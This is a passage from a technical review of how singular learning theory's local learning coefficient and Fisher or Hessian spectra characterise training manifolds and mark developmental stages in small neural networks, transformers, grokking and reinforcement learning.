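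Mao and colleagues therefore attribute part of the effect to the starting point. With normal starting weights, a classifier gives every class roughly the same probability, and successful training brings it close to the correct labels. Paths that share both ends can't differ as much as arbitrary paths. A map built from four points (the two ends and two averages of models part of the way along) preserved the distances about as well as the original map. Mao and colleagues also suggest that different networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

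### The linear theory

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) explain the training manifold for linear models in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*. They had noticed that linear classifiers follow paths much like those of deep networks trained on the same photographs. A map built from the linear models alone preserved the distances between all the models almost as well as a map built from all of them.

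Take $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and a linear model that has more weights than examples. Let $K$ be the matrix with entries $x_i \cdot x_j/n$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the input correlation matrix. If $r_t$ lists the errors on the $n$ examples after $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, then

$$r_t = (I - \alpha K)^t\, r_0.$$

Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, the error is multiplied by $1 - \alpha\mu$ at each step. After $T$ steps, the model has largely learned the directions with $\mu$ above $1/(\alpha T)$ and has learned little along the rest. The number of steps therefore plays a similar role to the resolution of the LLC sampler, whose threshold was $\gamma/(n\beta)$.

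Three quantities determine the shape of the training manifold. The first is the decay rate $c$ of the inputs, which sets the $i$th eigenvalue of $K$ to $e^{-(i-1)c}$. The second is the number of steps $T$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha T = 1000$, the model has learned about 14 directions, and every tenfold increase in $T$ adds between four and five more. The third is the ratio $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ of the typical size of the weights that generate the targets to that of the starting weights. When this ratio is large, the models start close together compared with how far they have to move.

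Mao and colleagues collect the errors from every step of many training runs and calculate their principal components. The result has two main parts, a path that all the runs share on average and the scatter around it due to different starting weights. The shared path mostly determines the largest components, and the scatter determines the tail. For the shared path, component $1 + 2i$ is smaller than the first by a factor of at least $\rho^{2i}/4$, where

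$$\rho = \exp\left(\frac{\pi^2}{2\ln(8\kappa - 4)}\right)$$

and $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K$ divided by the smallest. With 50 examples and $c = 0.2$, $\rho$ is about 1.5, so the eleventh component is at most 6% of the first. In their experiments, the decay was typically about twice as fast as the bound.

The bound holds for any targets, including random ones, which fits the finding that deep networks trained on random labels still follow a thin manifold. It gets weaker as the inputs get sloppier. If every eigenvalue of $K$ is the same, all the errors shrink at the same rate and the shared path is a straight line, which spans only one dimension. Sloppy inputs bend the path, because the model learns some directions long before others. But they also concentrate the initial scatter in a few directions, because the starting predictions differ mostly along the strongest patterns in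 the inputs. The net effect depends on how much scatter there is, which would explain why sloppy inputs helped the deep networks only when the networks started far apart.

The case of equal eigenvalues shows how important the starting weights are. After long training, the straight path accounts for a share

$$\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_*^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

of the total variance. For the three ratios that Mao and colleagues plot, 4.38, 1.32 and 0.33, this is 95%, 64% and 10%. The same inputs can therefore give a training manifold with essentially one dimension or with dozens.

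The theory also covers stochastic gradient descent, where noise from small batches adds to the scatter, and kernel methods, which replace the products $x_i \cdot x_j$ with another measure of similarity. It doesn't cover feature learning in deep networks, where the counterpart of $K$ changes during training.

### Flexible networks with few effective dimensions

In the biological models, the manifold was thin because smooth functions with limited parameters can produce only a narrow range of curves. Mao and colleagues concede that this explanation fails for deep networks. A large enough network can fit any labels, so its full model manifold fills the space of possible predictions on the training set. They conclude that the training manifold is thin because of the task, not because of limited flexibility. Their linear model is a fair test of this conclusion because it has more weights than examples,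 so it can also fit any targets.

The contrast with biology is less sharp when the weights are bounded. A linear model can fit any set of targets only if its weights can grow without limit. If their total size is bounded, the possible predictions form an ellipsoid whose widths are proportional to $\sqrt{\mu_i}$, where $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. With $c = 0.2$ and 50 examples, the narrowest width is less than 1% of the widest, so the manifold is again a hyper-ribbon. Limits on the parameters also produced the edges of the biological manifolds. In a network, small starting weights and a finite number of training steps could have a similar effect.

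Architecture can also produce sloppiness by itself. Mao and colleagues point out that a model's FIM can have rapidly decaying eigenvalues even when its input is a single number, which cannot itself be sloppy. The tanh network in the previous section had one input, yet its curvatures covered more than 15 orders of magnitude. In kernel methods, too, $K$ can be sloppy when the input correlations are not. The inputs are therefore not the only source of sloppiness, though the artificial datasets show that they matter when the architecture is fixed.

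### What the learning coefficient predicts

In singular learning theory, the degeneracy depends on both the data and the architecture. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on $K(w)$, which compares the model with the true distribution, so changing either can change $\lambda$. In the earlier linear network with 200 hidden neurons, for example, $\lambda$ was lowest when the correct output was always zero and rose with the number of nonzero singular values in the true matrix.

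Eigenvalue spectra, training manifolds and $\lambda$ respond differently to the same changes. The second and third columns of the table summarise the experiments above, and the last column follows from the definition of $\lambda$ and the formulas in earlier sections.

| Change | Fisher or Hessian spectrum | Training manifold | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising random labels | less sloppy | still thin | probably higher |
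| Making the input eigenvalues nearly equal | flat after the initial drop | still thin | usually unchanged |
| Making the network larger | similar shape in the few networks compared | similar path, faster progress | anything from no growth to growth in proportion to width |

For random labels, the prediction for $\lambda$ depends on what counts as the truth. If every new example gets a fresh random label, the best a network can do is ignore its input. Many different weights achieve this, so $\lambda$ is low, as in the linear network whose correct output is zero. But the networks that Bauer and colleagues trained had memorised one fixed set of random labels. If those labels are taken as the truth, one would expect the fit to depend on more details of the weights than it does for real labels, and $\lambda$ to be higher. The larger number of moderate and large eigenvalues supports this expectation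 but does not prove it, since each of them adds to $\hat\lambda$ at ordinary resolution.

The table gives a range for larger networks because, in the earlier zero-function examples, the effect of width on $\lambda$ depended on the activation function and on the solution. Comparing the two residual networks of very different sizes can't narrow this range, because their similar paths show that they made similar predictions, but not how many parameter settings in each network produce those predictions.

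The two theories differ most clearly in how their measures of degeneracy depend on the input distribution. If two input distributions have densities within a fixed factor of each other, replacing one with the other changes $K(w)$ by at most that factor and leaves $\lambda$ the same. For linear networks, $\lambda$ stays the same as long as no eigenvalue of the input covariance is zero. The eigenvalues of the FIM can change by many orders of magnitude even when $\lambda$ does not change.

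Linear regression on Yang and colleagues' artificial inputs is an example. With 200 weights, $\lambda$ is 100 for both kinds of input. But at a resolution of $10^4$ and a tether of $\gamma = 1$, the formula for quadratic losses gives $\hat\lambda \approx 100$ for $c = 0.001$ and only 54 for $c = 0.1$. The second estimate should approach 100 as the resolution rises, but it gets close only beyond about $10^9$. Below that, someone measuring $\hat\lambda$ would find that the sloppier data ($c = 0.1$) gave the more degenerate model, although the true learning coefficients are equal.

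## Does the local learning coefficient mark new stages in training?

In several small networks, the trend in the estimated LLC changes at about the time the network learns to do something new. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to neural networks, and their collaborators have used these changes to divide training into stages. The stages match known events fairly well, but the researchers matched them after training had finished. The estimate also rises when some abilities appear and falls when others do.

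The idea that the local learning coefficient (LLC) marks new stages comes from the free-energy argument for phase transitions, in which the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher $\lambda$ as the number of samples grows. If gradient descent makes similar moves during training, the LLC should rise whenever the network changes its solution and level off in between.

### Two small transformers

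*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for these plateaus in two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The first, a two-layer language model with 3.4 million parameters, learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 50,000 training steps on about 5 billion tokens. It consisted mainly of attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens.

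The second transformer had about 52,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each training sequence contained eight pairs $(x, y)$, where $y = t \cdot x$ plus noise, and each sequence had its own random vector $t$. To predict $y$ well, the model had to estimate $t$ from the earlier pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from its input without changing its weights.

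At each checkpoint of the language model, the team ran 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps, with a step size of 0.001, a resolution $n\beta$ of about 22 and a tether of $\gamma = 100$ (a table in the paper gives $\gamma = 200$). For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps with a step size of 0.0003 and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each chain. These settings imply that the resolution and the tether were both about 67.

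These resolutions are low. By the formula for quadratic losses, a direction makes at least half of its full contribution only if its curvature exceeds about 4.6 in the language model or 1 in the regression model. The curves therefore mainly reflect the stiffer directions and may be far from the true $\lambda$.

At these low-resolution settings, a slope in the loss lowers the estimate only slightly, which helps because few of these checkpoints were minima. On a plain slope with a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate would be about −0.05 for the language model and −0.7 for the regression model, compared with −3,000 at the settings of the earlier digit-recognition experiment. This may explain why Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training, which they describe as an open theoretical problem.

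To find stage boundaries, they smoothed the LLC curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the number of steps. They put a boundary wherever the slope was zero or reached a minimum close to zero. Eight of the resulting stages coincided with changes they could identify.

| Model | Steps | Estimated LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | rose | learned which token tends to follow which |
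| Language | 900–6,500 | rose | began to use token positions; learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | fell | some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | rose | induction heads formed; in-context learning improved |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | rose | learned the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs, which is zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | rose | learned to use the earlier pairs |
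| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | fell | got worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights shrank to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | fell | the shrinking continued and spread to earlier layers |

An induction head completes repeated patterns. If an unusual name appears in a text and the name's first token appears again later, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and predicts the token that followed it. Induction heads rely on heads in the layer below that attend to the previous token. These previous-token heads formed in the language model's third stage, and the induction heads formed in its fourth. Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. The difference became more negative as the induction heads formed.

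The first boundary has good support too. The language model's predictions were closest to the actual statistics of token pairs near step 900. Deleting its information about token positions made almost no difference to the loss before then, but raised it afterwards.

### Boundaries without a counterpart

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in either model's last stage, which begins at step 17,000 in the language model and step 320,000 in the regression model. They also trained each model from five random seeds. The language model's first four stages appeared in every run, but in three runs the rule split the last stage. The researchers drew no conclusions from these extra boundaries because late estimates are noisy. The regression model's five stages appeared in every run, with little variation.

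The first boundary on a one-layer language model's LLC curve came at about step 400, when the estimate turned downwards. The team did not investigate why. At the second boundary, at step 900, the model went through the same changes as the two-layer model.

Some changes also happened without a stage boundary. At about step 23,000, the regression model stopped getting better at using the later pairs in a sequence but kept improving on the early ones. Near the end of the same stage, several attention heads settled into fixed patterns that did not depend on the input. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce separate plateaus.

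The choice of rule matters more for some boundaries than for others. If the curve turns from rising to falling, it has a peak on any time axis. But in the middle of a long rise or fall, the point where the curve is least steep depends on whether time is measured in steps or in their logarithm. The boundaries at step 900 in the language model and at steps 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression model are least-steep points of this kind. Independent evidence supports the first two, but the case for the boundary at 126,000 is weak because the normalisation weights were shrinking both before and after it. The amount of smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the threshold for "close to zero" also affect the boundaries.

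In the regression model, the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC was not needed to find them. The boundaries in the language model are harder to see in the loss, so that model makes a better case for using the LLC.

### Why the estimate falls

The free-energy argument for phase transitions explains why the LLC rises as the loss drops, but not why the LLC fell in three of the eight stages. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the shrinking normalisation weights partly explain the fall. If a layer's output loses one dimension, the column of the next weight matrix that multiplied it no longer has any effect. If that matrix has 64 outputs, this frees 64 parameters and lowers $\lambda$ by up to 32.

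The true $\lambda$ falls by this amount only if the weights reach exactly zero. At a resolution of 67, very small weights also lower the estimate $\hat\lambda$, but they leave $\lambda$ unchanged. The fall in $\hat\lambda$ is therefore good evidence that the network became less sensitive to many of its parameters, but not that it reached a singularity.

Bayesian theory favours the more degenerate of two equally good solutions. But an ideal Bayesian learner would have concentrated on that solution from the start, so the delay must come from gradient descent. The fall in the language model's local learning coefficient is harder to explain, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that it may involve interactions between heads. Although their title uses the word "drives", they say they have not established a causal link between degeneracy and the new structures.

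### Grokking

Some networks fit their training examples perfectly, fail on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly begin to generalise. Researchers call this grokking and often study it with modular addition. The task is a useful test of the local learning coefficient because the training loss is close to zero before and after the change, and so hardly reveals it.

Panickssery and Vaintrob made the first LLC measurements on this task in an October 2023 hackathon project, using networks trained to add numbers modulo a prime $p$. They found that the LLC of networks that had generalised grew linearly with $p$ (recounted in Lakkapragada, 2025, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*). This result describes networks after training and does not provide a way to detect when grokking begins.

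Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived formulas for the LLC in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. For modular addition, each of the $K$ hidden neurons has $2p$ incoming weights and $p$ outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and quartering the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, so every neuron has one free direction. At a typical exact solution in a network that is not too wide, this is the only degeneracy, and

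$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}.$$

With $p = 53$ and 128 neurons, $\lambda$ is 10,112, just below half the parameter count, which is 10,176. A much lower value requires a special solution. For example, if the network uses only 64 distinct neurons, the formula applies with $K = 64$ under certain smoothness conditions and gives 5,056. At fixed width, the formula is linear in $p$, as in the measurements of Panickssery and Vaintrob.

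Cullen and colleagues conclude that during grokking, a network moves from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. In their experiments, the LLC curve tracked the onset of generalisation. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so in principle this method could detect such a change without test examples. However, a network that has memorised its examples is near a minimum of the training loss but not of the population loss, so its estimated LLC describes the geometry of the loss on that particular dataset.

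Singular learning theory doesn't predict when grokking will happen. The free-energy argument gives the sample size at which the posterior shifts from one solution to another, but the dataset stays the same during grokking. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to identify which solution the posterior concentrates on, and attribute the timing to the optimiser.

Lakkapragada tried to predict when networks grok. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums as training data, and 168 grokked. For each of these, he estimated the LLC before and after grokking, with SGLD chains of 500 steps, a step size of 0.003 and a tether of 5. He hypothesized, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, that the waiting time before grokking grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between the two solutions.

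The logarithm of the waiting time varied with the change in free energy, but the relationship was weak. Lakkapragada considers the direction consistent with the hypothesis, although his formula as printed, with a positive inverse temperature, implies the opposite slope. The analogy with chemistry is also incomplete, because the rate of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the energy difference between them. Lakkapragada lists estimating that barrier as future work.

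He repeated the test on 60 very small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which go through several transitions in one run. The slope of the fitted line changed sign depending on how he detected the transitions, so he calls the result inconclusive. His sampling chains were also too short. They ran for 400 steps, but with a step size of 0.0005 and a tether of 1, a chain needs about 4,000 steps to settle along flat directions.

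Another of Lakkapragada's experiments shows how a low estimate can mislead. He fitted polynomials with up to about 1,000 coefficients to 500 points. A polynomial model is regular, so $\lambda$ should be half the number of coefficients, but his estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrower range. Nearly flat directions are a better explanation than the one he gives. High powers of $x$ look very similar on a short interval, which gives the sloppy spectrum that Waterfall and colleagues described. When there are more coefficients than points, the training loss also has exactly flat directions. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials may agree on a limited range, but two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical.

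A fall in the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) during grokking could be due to directions that became nearly flat. When architectures differ, a lower LLC does not always go with better generalisation. On a sine-wave task, Lakkapragada found a lower estimate for a wide network meant to memorise than for a compact model meant to generalise.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent and learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends Watanabe's free-energy formula to this setting. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own. The theory suggested that regret should drop suddenly between plateaus during training, and that the LLC should rise at each drop.

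The team tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earned one point for reaching the cheese, multiplied by 0.98 for each extra step it took. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random location in the rest. A convolutional network controlled the mouse and, judging by its layer sizes, had roughly 200,000 parameters.

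Most runs went through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. In 25 runs, the average LLC estimates for the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The estimate rose quickly at each transition. During the last phase it declined gradually, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

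For each estimate, the team ran five chains of 6,000 steps, using a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each parameter. They set the resolution to 1,000, the tether to 200 and the step size to $10^{-6}$. Dividing an estimate by the resolution gives the average excess regret along the chain, which was 0.33 in the last phase. Since the reward for an episode can't exceed 1, the sampled policies had lost, on average, at least a third of the best possible reward. This loss is much larger than the small tolerance in the definition of $\lambda$.

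Part of the rise in the LLC may also have a simpler explanation. A good policy has more reward to lose than a poor one, so disturbing its weights can raise the regret by more. The team also considered whether the LLC might just be regret in another form. In the 23 runs with all three phases, they found that the change in LLC per unit of regret differed between the two transitions ($p \approx 0.0001$). This rules out a straight-line relationship but not a curved one. The overall size of the weights, another possible simple explanation, rose smoothly rather than in steps.

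When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner and a mouse that looks for cheese both do perfectly, so regret is zero in the second and third phases. Yet the LLC estimate computed only on these episodes often had a spike or a sudden change of slope at the transition between the two phases.

This is the best example of a stage that appears in the LLC but not in the reward, though it has limits. The LLC estimates in the restricted test varied much more, both within and between runs, than those on the full set of episodes. The team reports that the signal was frequent but gives no rate of misses or false alarms. Regret on the full set of episodes clearly showed the transition, so it was missing from the reward curve only in the restricted test.

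### Influence peaks

The same kind of sampling can show which training examples matter at each stage. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of example $i$ on example $j$ as minus the covariance of their losses, $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$, over parameters sampled near a checkpoint. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one example lowers the loss on the other.

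Suppose that the posterior is split between two solutions $U$ and $V$, with shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each solution, and the other is

$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,\big(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V}\big)\big(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V}\big),$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in solution $U$. This second part is largest when the posterior is evenly split, at about 25 times its value when one solution holds 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that influence would peak at transitions, most strongly for the examples on which the solutions disagree.

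The test used a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. Such a network learns broad distinctions first, so it separates animals from plants before it separates mammals from birds. While the network was learning the first distinction, training on "dog" improved its performance on "sparrow". Once it was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" worsened that performance. The influence of one example on another peaked as the network began to learn each distinction.

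The sampler used an inverse temperature of 1,000, a step size of 0.001 and a tether of 5,000. The team checked the pattern by retraining without one example and obtained similar curves. They also removed examples for short periods, and the loss changed most when they did this at the predicted peak. This test is stronger evidence than a match between two curves because it intervenes on training. In language models, they report that influence changes suddenly around known transitions for tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters.

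The peaks need not come from a posterior split between two solutions, because the tether keeps the chain near one checkpoint and it may never visit the other solution. When two losses are linear in the weights, their sampled covariance is $g_i \cdot g_j/\gamma$, where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are their gradients and $\gamma$ is the strength of the tether. This can be large when both losses are changing quickly, so comparing gradients directly might reveal the same peaks without any sampling.

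The result is also only indirect evidence about LLC curves. The covariances summed over all pairs of examples equal the variance of the total loss, which Imai's estimator is based on. A peak in influence could therefore appear in that estimator even if the usual one, based on the average loss, hardly changed.

### From hindsight to forecasts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective. Researchers detect a transition and match it to a known event only after training. According to the survey, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

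Two results are almost exceptions. The reinforcement-learning theory implied in advance that the LLC should rise when regret drops, but not when in training this would happen. The same study has a formula that gives the time of the first transition to within about 9%, but the team fitted it to finished runs, and its inputs are the discount factor and how often the cheese appears at random, not the LLC.

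The difficulty is partly theoretical. Calculating when the posterior will move from solution A to solution B requires the loss and LLC of both, but during training researchers can measure only those of A. To forecast the move, they would need a way to estimate the loss and LLC of a solution the network hasn't found yet, and a rule for converting training steps into samples.

A simpler problem with the plateau rule is that it places a boundary where the slope is smallest, which is only clear once later checkpoints show the slope growing again. The rule may still give useful warning of what comes next. In the two-layer language model, the LLC estimate peaked at step 6,500, and the induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. But a direct measure of the heads' weights showed that they had begun to work together before the peak. The LLC's advantage over that measure is that it can be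 used without knowing which heads to watch.

Hindsight also makes it easier to find matches. Hoogland and colleagues tracked so many quantities, including scores for token pairs, short sequences, positions and several kinds of attention head, that some would probably change near any boundary. The paper does not report how well randomly placed boundaries would match these changes. Consistency across seeds shows that the boundaries are reproducible, but not that they are the right ones.

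The LLC also needs to be compared with stronger alternatives. Hoogland and colleagues compared it with the loss, the size of the weights and some Hessian statistics. Barez and colleagues describe other methods that need no prior knowledge of the mechanism. One groups training examples whose losses fall at the same time, and another fits a statistical model with distinct phases to ordinary training metrics. Both could be applied to the same checkpoints as the LLC. They also describe a forecasting method that fine-tunes small models on a task and uses the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times more compute will have the ability.

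The LLC's usefulness as a warning system depends partly on how much compute it takes to estimate. Estimating it across the checkpoints of the two-layer language model took about 200 GPU hours, while training the model took about six. Using fewer chains reduced the estimation time to about two TPU hours per run, not much more than the 1.5 hours needed for training, but made the curves noisier. To smooth them, the team also used the same random noise at every checkpoint, which helps with comparisons over time but can hide how uncertain each value is.

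Hoogland and colleagues also used hindsight to choose their sampler settings. For the regression model, they tuned the settings on final checkpoints and then checked them on some earlier ones. In a live run, the final checkpoint doesn't exist yet, and settings that work at one stage can make the sampling chains diverge at another.

The transformers in which studies have reported LLC stages are also tiny by current standards, and several of the studies share authors. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measured the LLC of single heads rather than whole models, but it also used a two-layer transformer. In a larger model, many abilities may develop at once, and the rises and falls in LLC that accompany them could cancel out in a single value for the whole model.

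For a convincing test, researchers would use a few training runs to choose the sampler settings and the rule for marking stage boundaries, then apply both unchanged to new runs as they train. They would record each warning before checking the model's abilities, and count false alarms as well as successes. They would also need to show that the local learning coefficient gives earlier or more reliable warnings than the slope of the loss, which takes almost no computation.

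## Do Fisher and Hessian spectra mark the same stages?

They mark only some of the same stages. In two small transformers, the Hessian and the estimated LLC, measured at the same checkpoints, change together at some stage boundaries but move in opposite directions for long stretches of training. Much of this disagreement could arise even if the loss were perfectly quadratic, so it isn't good evidence that the LLC detects higher-order flatness.

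Most spectral research on training stages uses the same matrices as sloppy-model research. Sloppy-model researchers study how the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, but researchers looking for stages usually reduce the matrix to one number, such as the trace, which a few large eigenvalues can dominate. Studies by Bauer and colleagues and by Mao did follow sloppy spectra through training. In the Bauer study, the long tail emerged as the network learned. Neither study tested whether the spectrum could detect new abilities.

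### What each measure costs

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers avoid writing it out. Instead, they compute products $Hv$ of the Hessian with a chosen vector $v$. Each product takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient. To estimate the trace, they fill $v$ with random entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and average $v^\top H v$ over many vectors. The terms from off-diagonal entries cancel on average, leaving the sum of the diagonal, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

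| Measure | What it depends on | Typical work at one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | total curvature, often mostly the stiffest directions | tens of products $Hv$ |
| Top eigenvalue | the stiffest direction only | tens of products, one after another |
| Effective rank | number of directions above a threshold | about 100 products per random vector |
| Slope of the log-spectrum | number of directions in each factor of ten | thousands of separate gradients |
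| Estimated LLC | soft count of directions above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, plus higher-order terms | hundreds or thousands of sampling steps |

As Hoogland and colleagues argue, estimating the LLC scales better than estimating the full Hessian, whose size grows with the square of the parameter count. But the trace and the top eigenvalue can be estimated without the full matrix. Wang and colleagues found that estimating the trace and the LLC took comparable amounts of computation. For the trace, they used 100 texts and 50 random vectors, or 5,000 Hessian-vector products, each on a single text. For the LLC, they used four chains of 200 steps, or 80,000 single-text gradients if each batch held 100 texts. They also found the trace easier to set up, because its settings affected little besides the noise in the estimate.

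In larger models, researchers mostly use substitutes. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates the top eigenvalue of language models by perturbing their weights. For a 14-million-parameter model, this estimate closely followed the true value at checkpoints throughout pretraining. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses only gradients to estimate the Hessian trace for models with about 100 million trainable parameters. This estimate relies on the Hessian being equal to the FIM, which may not be true in the middle of training.

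The slope of the log-spectrum is the hardest of these measures to obtain, because it depends on small eigenvalues as well as large ones. A method that uses a few dozen matrix-vector products can find the largest eigenvalues accurately but can't distinguish an eigenvalue of $10^{-6}$ from one of $10^{-8}$. Bauer and colleagues needed 15,000 gradients to trace the tail of the spectrum at a single checkpoint of a small image classifier.

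### Fisher information and critical periods

Researchers used the trace of the FIM to mark a stage of training before anyone used the LLC for this purpose. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether neural networks have critical periods like those known from neuroscience. For example, a kitten with one eye covered during its first months may never see well with that eye, while the same treatment later does little harm.

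The team trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and blurred the images at the start of training by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After removing the blur, they trained for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high. In a second experiment, they blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different times. The blur did the most damage in the early period of rapid learning, with the effect peaking around epoch 30. Temporarily turning the images upside down or shuffling the class labels had no lasting effect.

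They then measured the FIM's trace in a network that had never seen blurred images, using

$$\mathrm{tr}\,I(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)\big\|^2,$$

with the labels $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. The trace rose sharply while accuracy was improving fast, then fell as accuracy levelled off. Its curve closely followed the network's sensitivity to blur. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as forgetting of irrelevant detail.

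This evidence is stronger than a match between two training curves, because the sensitivity comes from an intervention. But each curve has only one main rise and fall, so the two could match without being closely connected. The network's growing confidence could also explain the fall in the trace. An approximate log-determinant of the FIM, which gives more weight to small eigenvalues than the trace does, followed the same trend, so the fall probably wasn't limited to a few stiff directions. Growing confidence could still be the cause, though, because it can shrink all the eigenvalues together.

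The level of the trace is hard to compare between runs. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) reports that after 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, networks trained with small batches had a much lower trace than those trained with large ones. Networks trained on fewer classes also had a lower trace.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the rises and falls of the LLC in individual attention heads mirror these two phases. Their evidence comes from ordinary training of a language model. Testing the link would require measuring the LLC in a network whose sensitivity to blur is known.

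### Comparisons on the same checkpoints

Hoogland and colleagues used 1,024 samples to compute the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues for their regression transformer. Wang and colleagues computed the Hessian trace, the FIM trace and an approximate Hessian rank for the two-layer language model. The table compares the trace with the LLC, using the stage boundaries from the previous section.

| Model | Training steps | Estimated LLC | Hessian trace |
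|---|---|---|---|
| Language | around 900 | stage boundary | also changes |
| Language | around 6,500 | begins to fall | no clear change |
| Language | around 8,500 | begins to rise again | also changes |
| Language | after 17,000 | mostly stops rising | keeps rising |
| Regression | 1,000–20,000 | rises | rises |
| Regression | 20,000–40,000 | rises | falls |
| Regression | 40,000–120,000 | falls | falls |
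| Regression | after 120,000 | falls | rises |

In the language model, the FIM trace had much the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier, because Wang and colleagues had to generate new text from the model at every checkpoint. They used 30 texts and five random vectors, far fewer than for the Hessian trace.

The agreement between the trace and the LLC estimate at steps 900 and 8,500 is good evidence that something changed there. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points, so a numerical error in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

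Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian failed to detect three of the four boundaries in the regression model. That conclusion assumes that the LLC boundaries are correct. The curvature measures turned downwards at about step 20,000, where the LLC has no boundary. Shortly afterwards, the model stopped improving on the later pairs in a sequence. The timing could be a coincidence, or the curvature measures could have picked up a change that the LLC missed.

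The upturn at about step 120,000 gives some independent support for the nearby LLC boundary at 126,000, for which the other evidence was weak.

A third study, *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (2024), tracked the Hessian trace and the estimated LLC through the same training runs to compare natural gradient descent, which uses the FIM to rescale each step, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It was not designed to find stages.

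### Why the trace and the LLC can disagree

For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate is half a soft count of the curvatures above $\gamma/(n\beta)$. If every curvature is far below that threshold, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The two measures are the same apart from a constant at low enough resolution, but $\hat\lambda$ approaches half the Hessian's rank at high resolution. Lau and colleagues note a related link with flatness measures based on the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise is added to the weights. That rise is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$ for noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They argue that Gaussian noise is the wrong choice for a singular model, whose posterior is not Gaussian.

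Between these extremes, the difference arises because each direction can contribute at most $1/2$ to $\hat\lambda$. Suppose a network has one direction with curvature 5,000 and 1,000 directions with curvature 1. The stiff direction makes up 83% of the trace but less than 1% of $\hat\lambda$ at the settings Wang and colleagues used ($n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 200$).

Now suppose training halves the large curvature and doubles the small ones. The trace falls from 6,000 to 4,500, while $\hat\lambda$ rises from 66 to 116. The loss in this example is exactly quadratic, so neither higher-order flatness nor sampling error contributes to these changes. Curvatures of this size are realistic for the language model, whose largest eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training.

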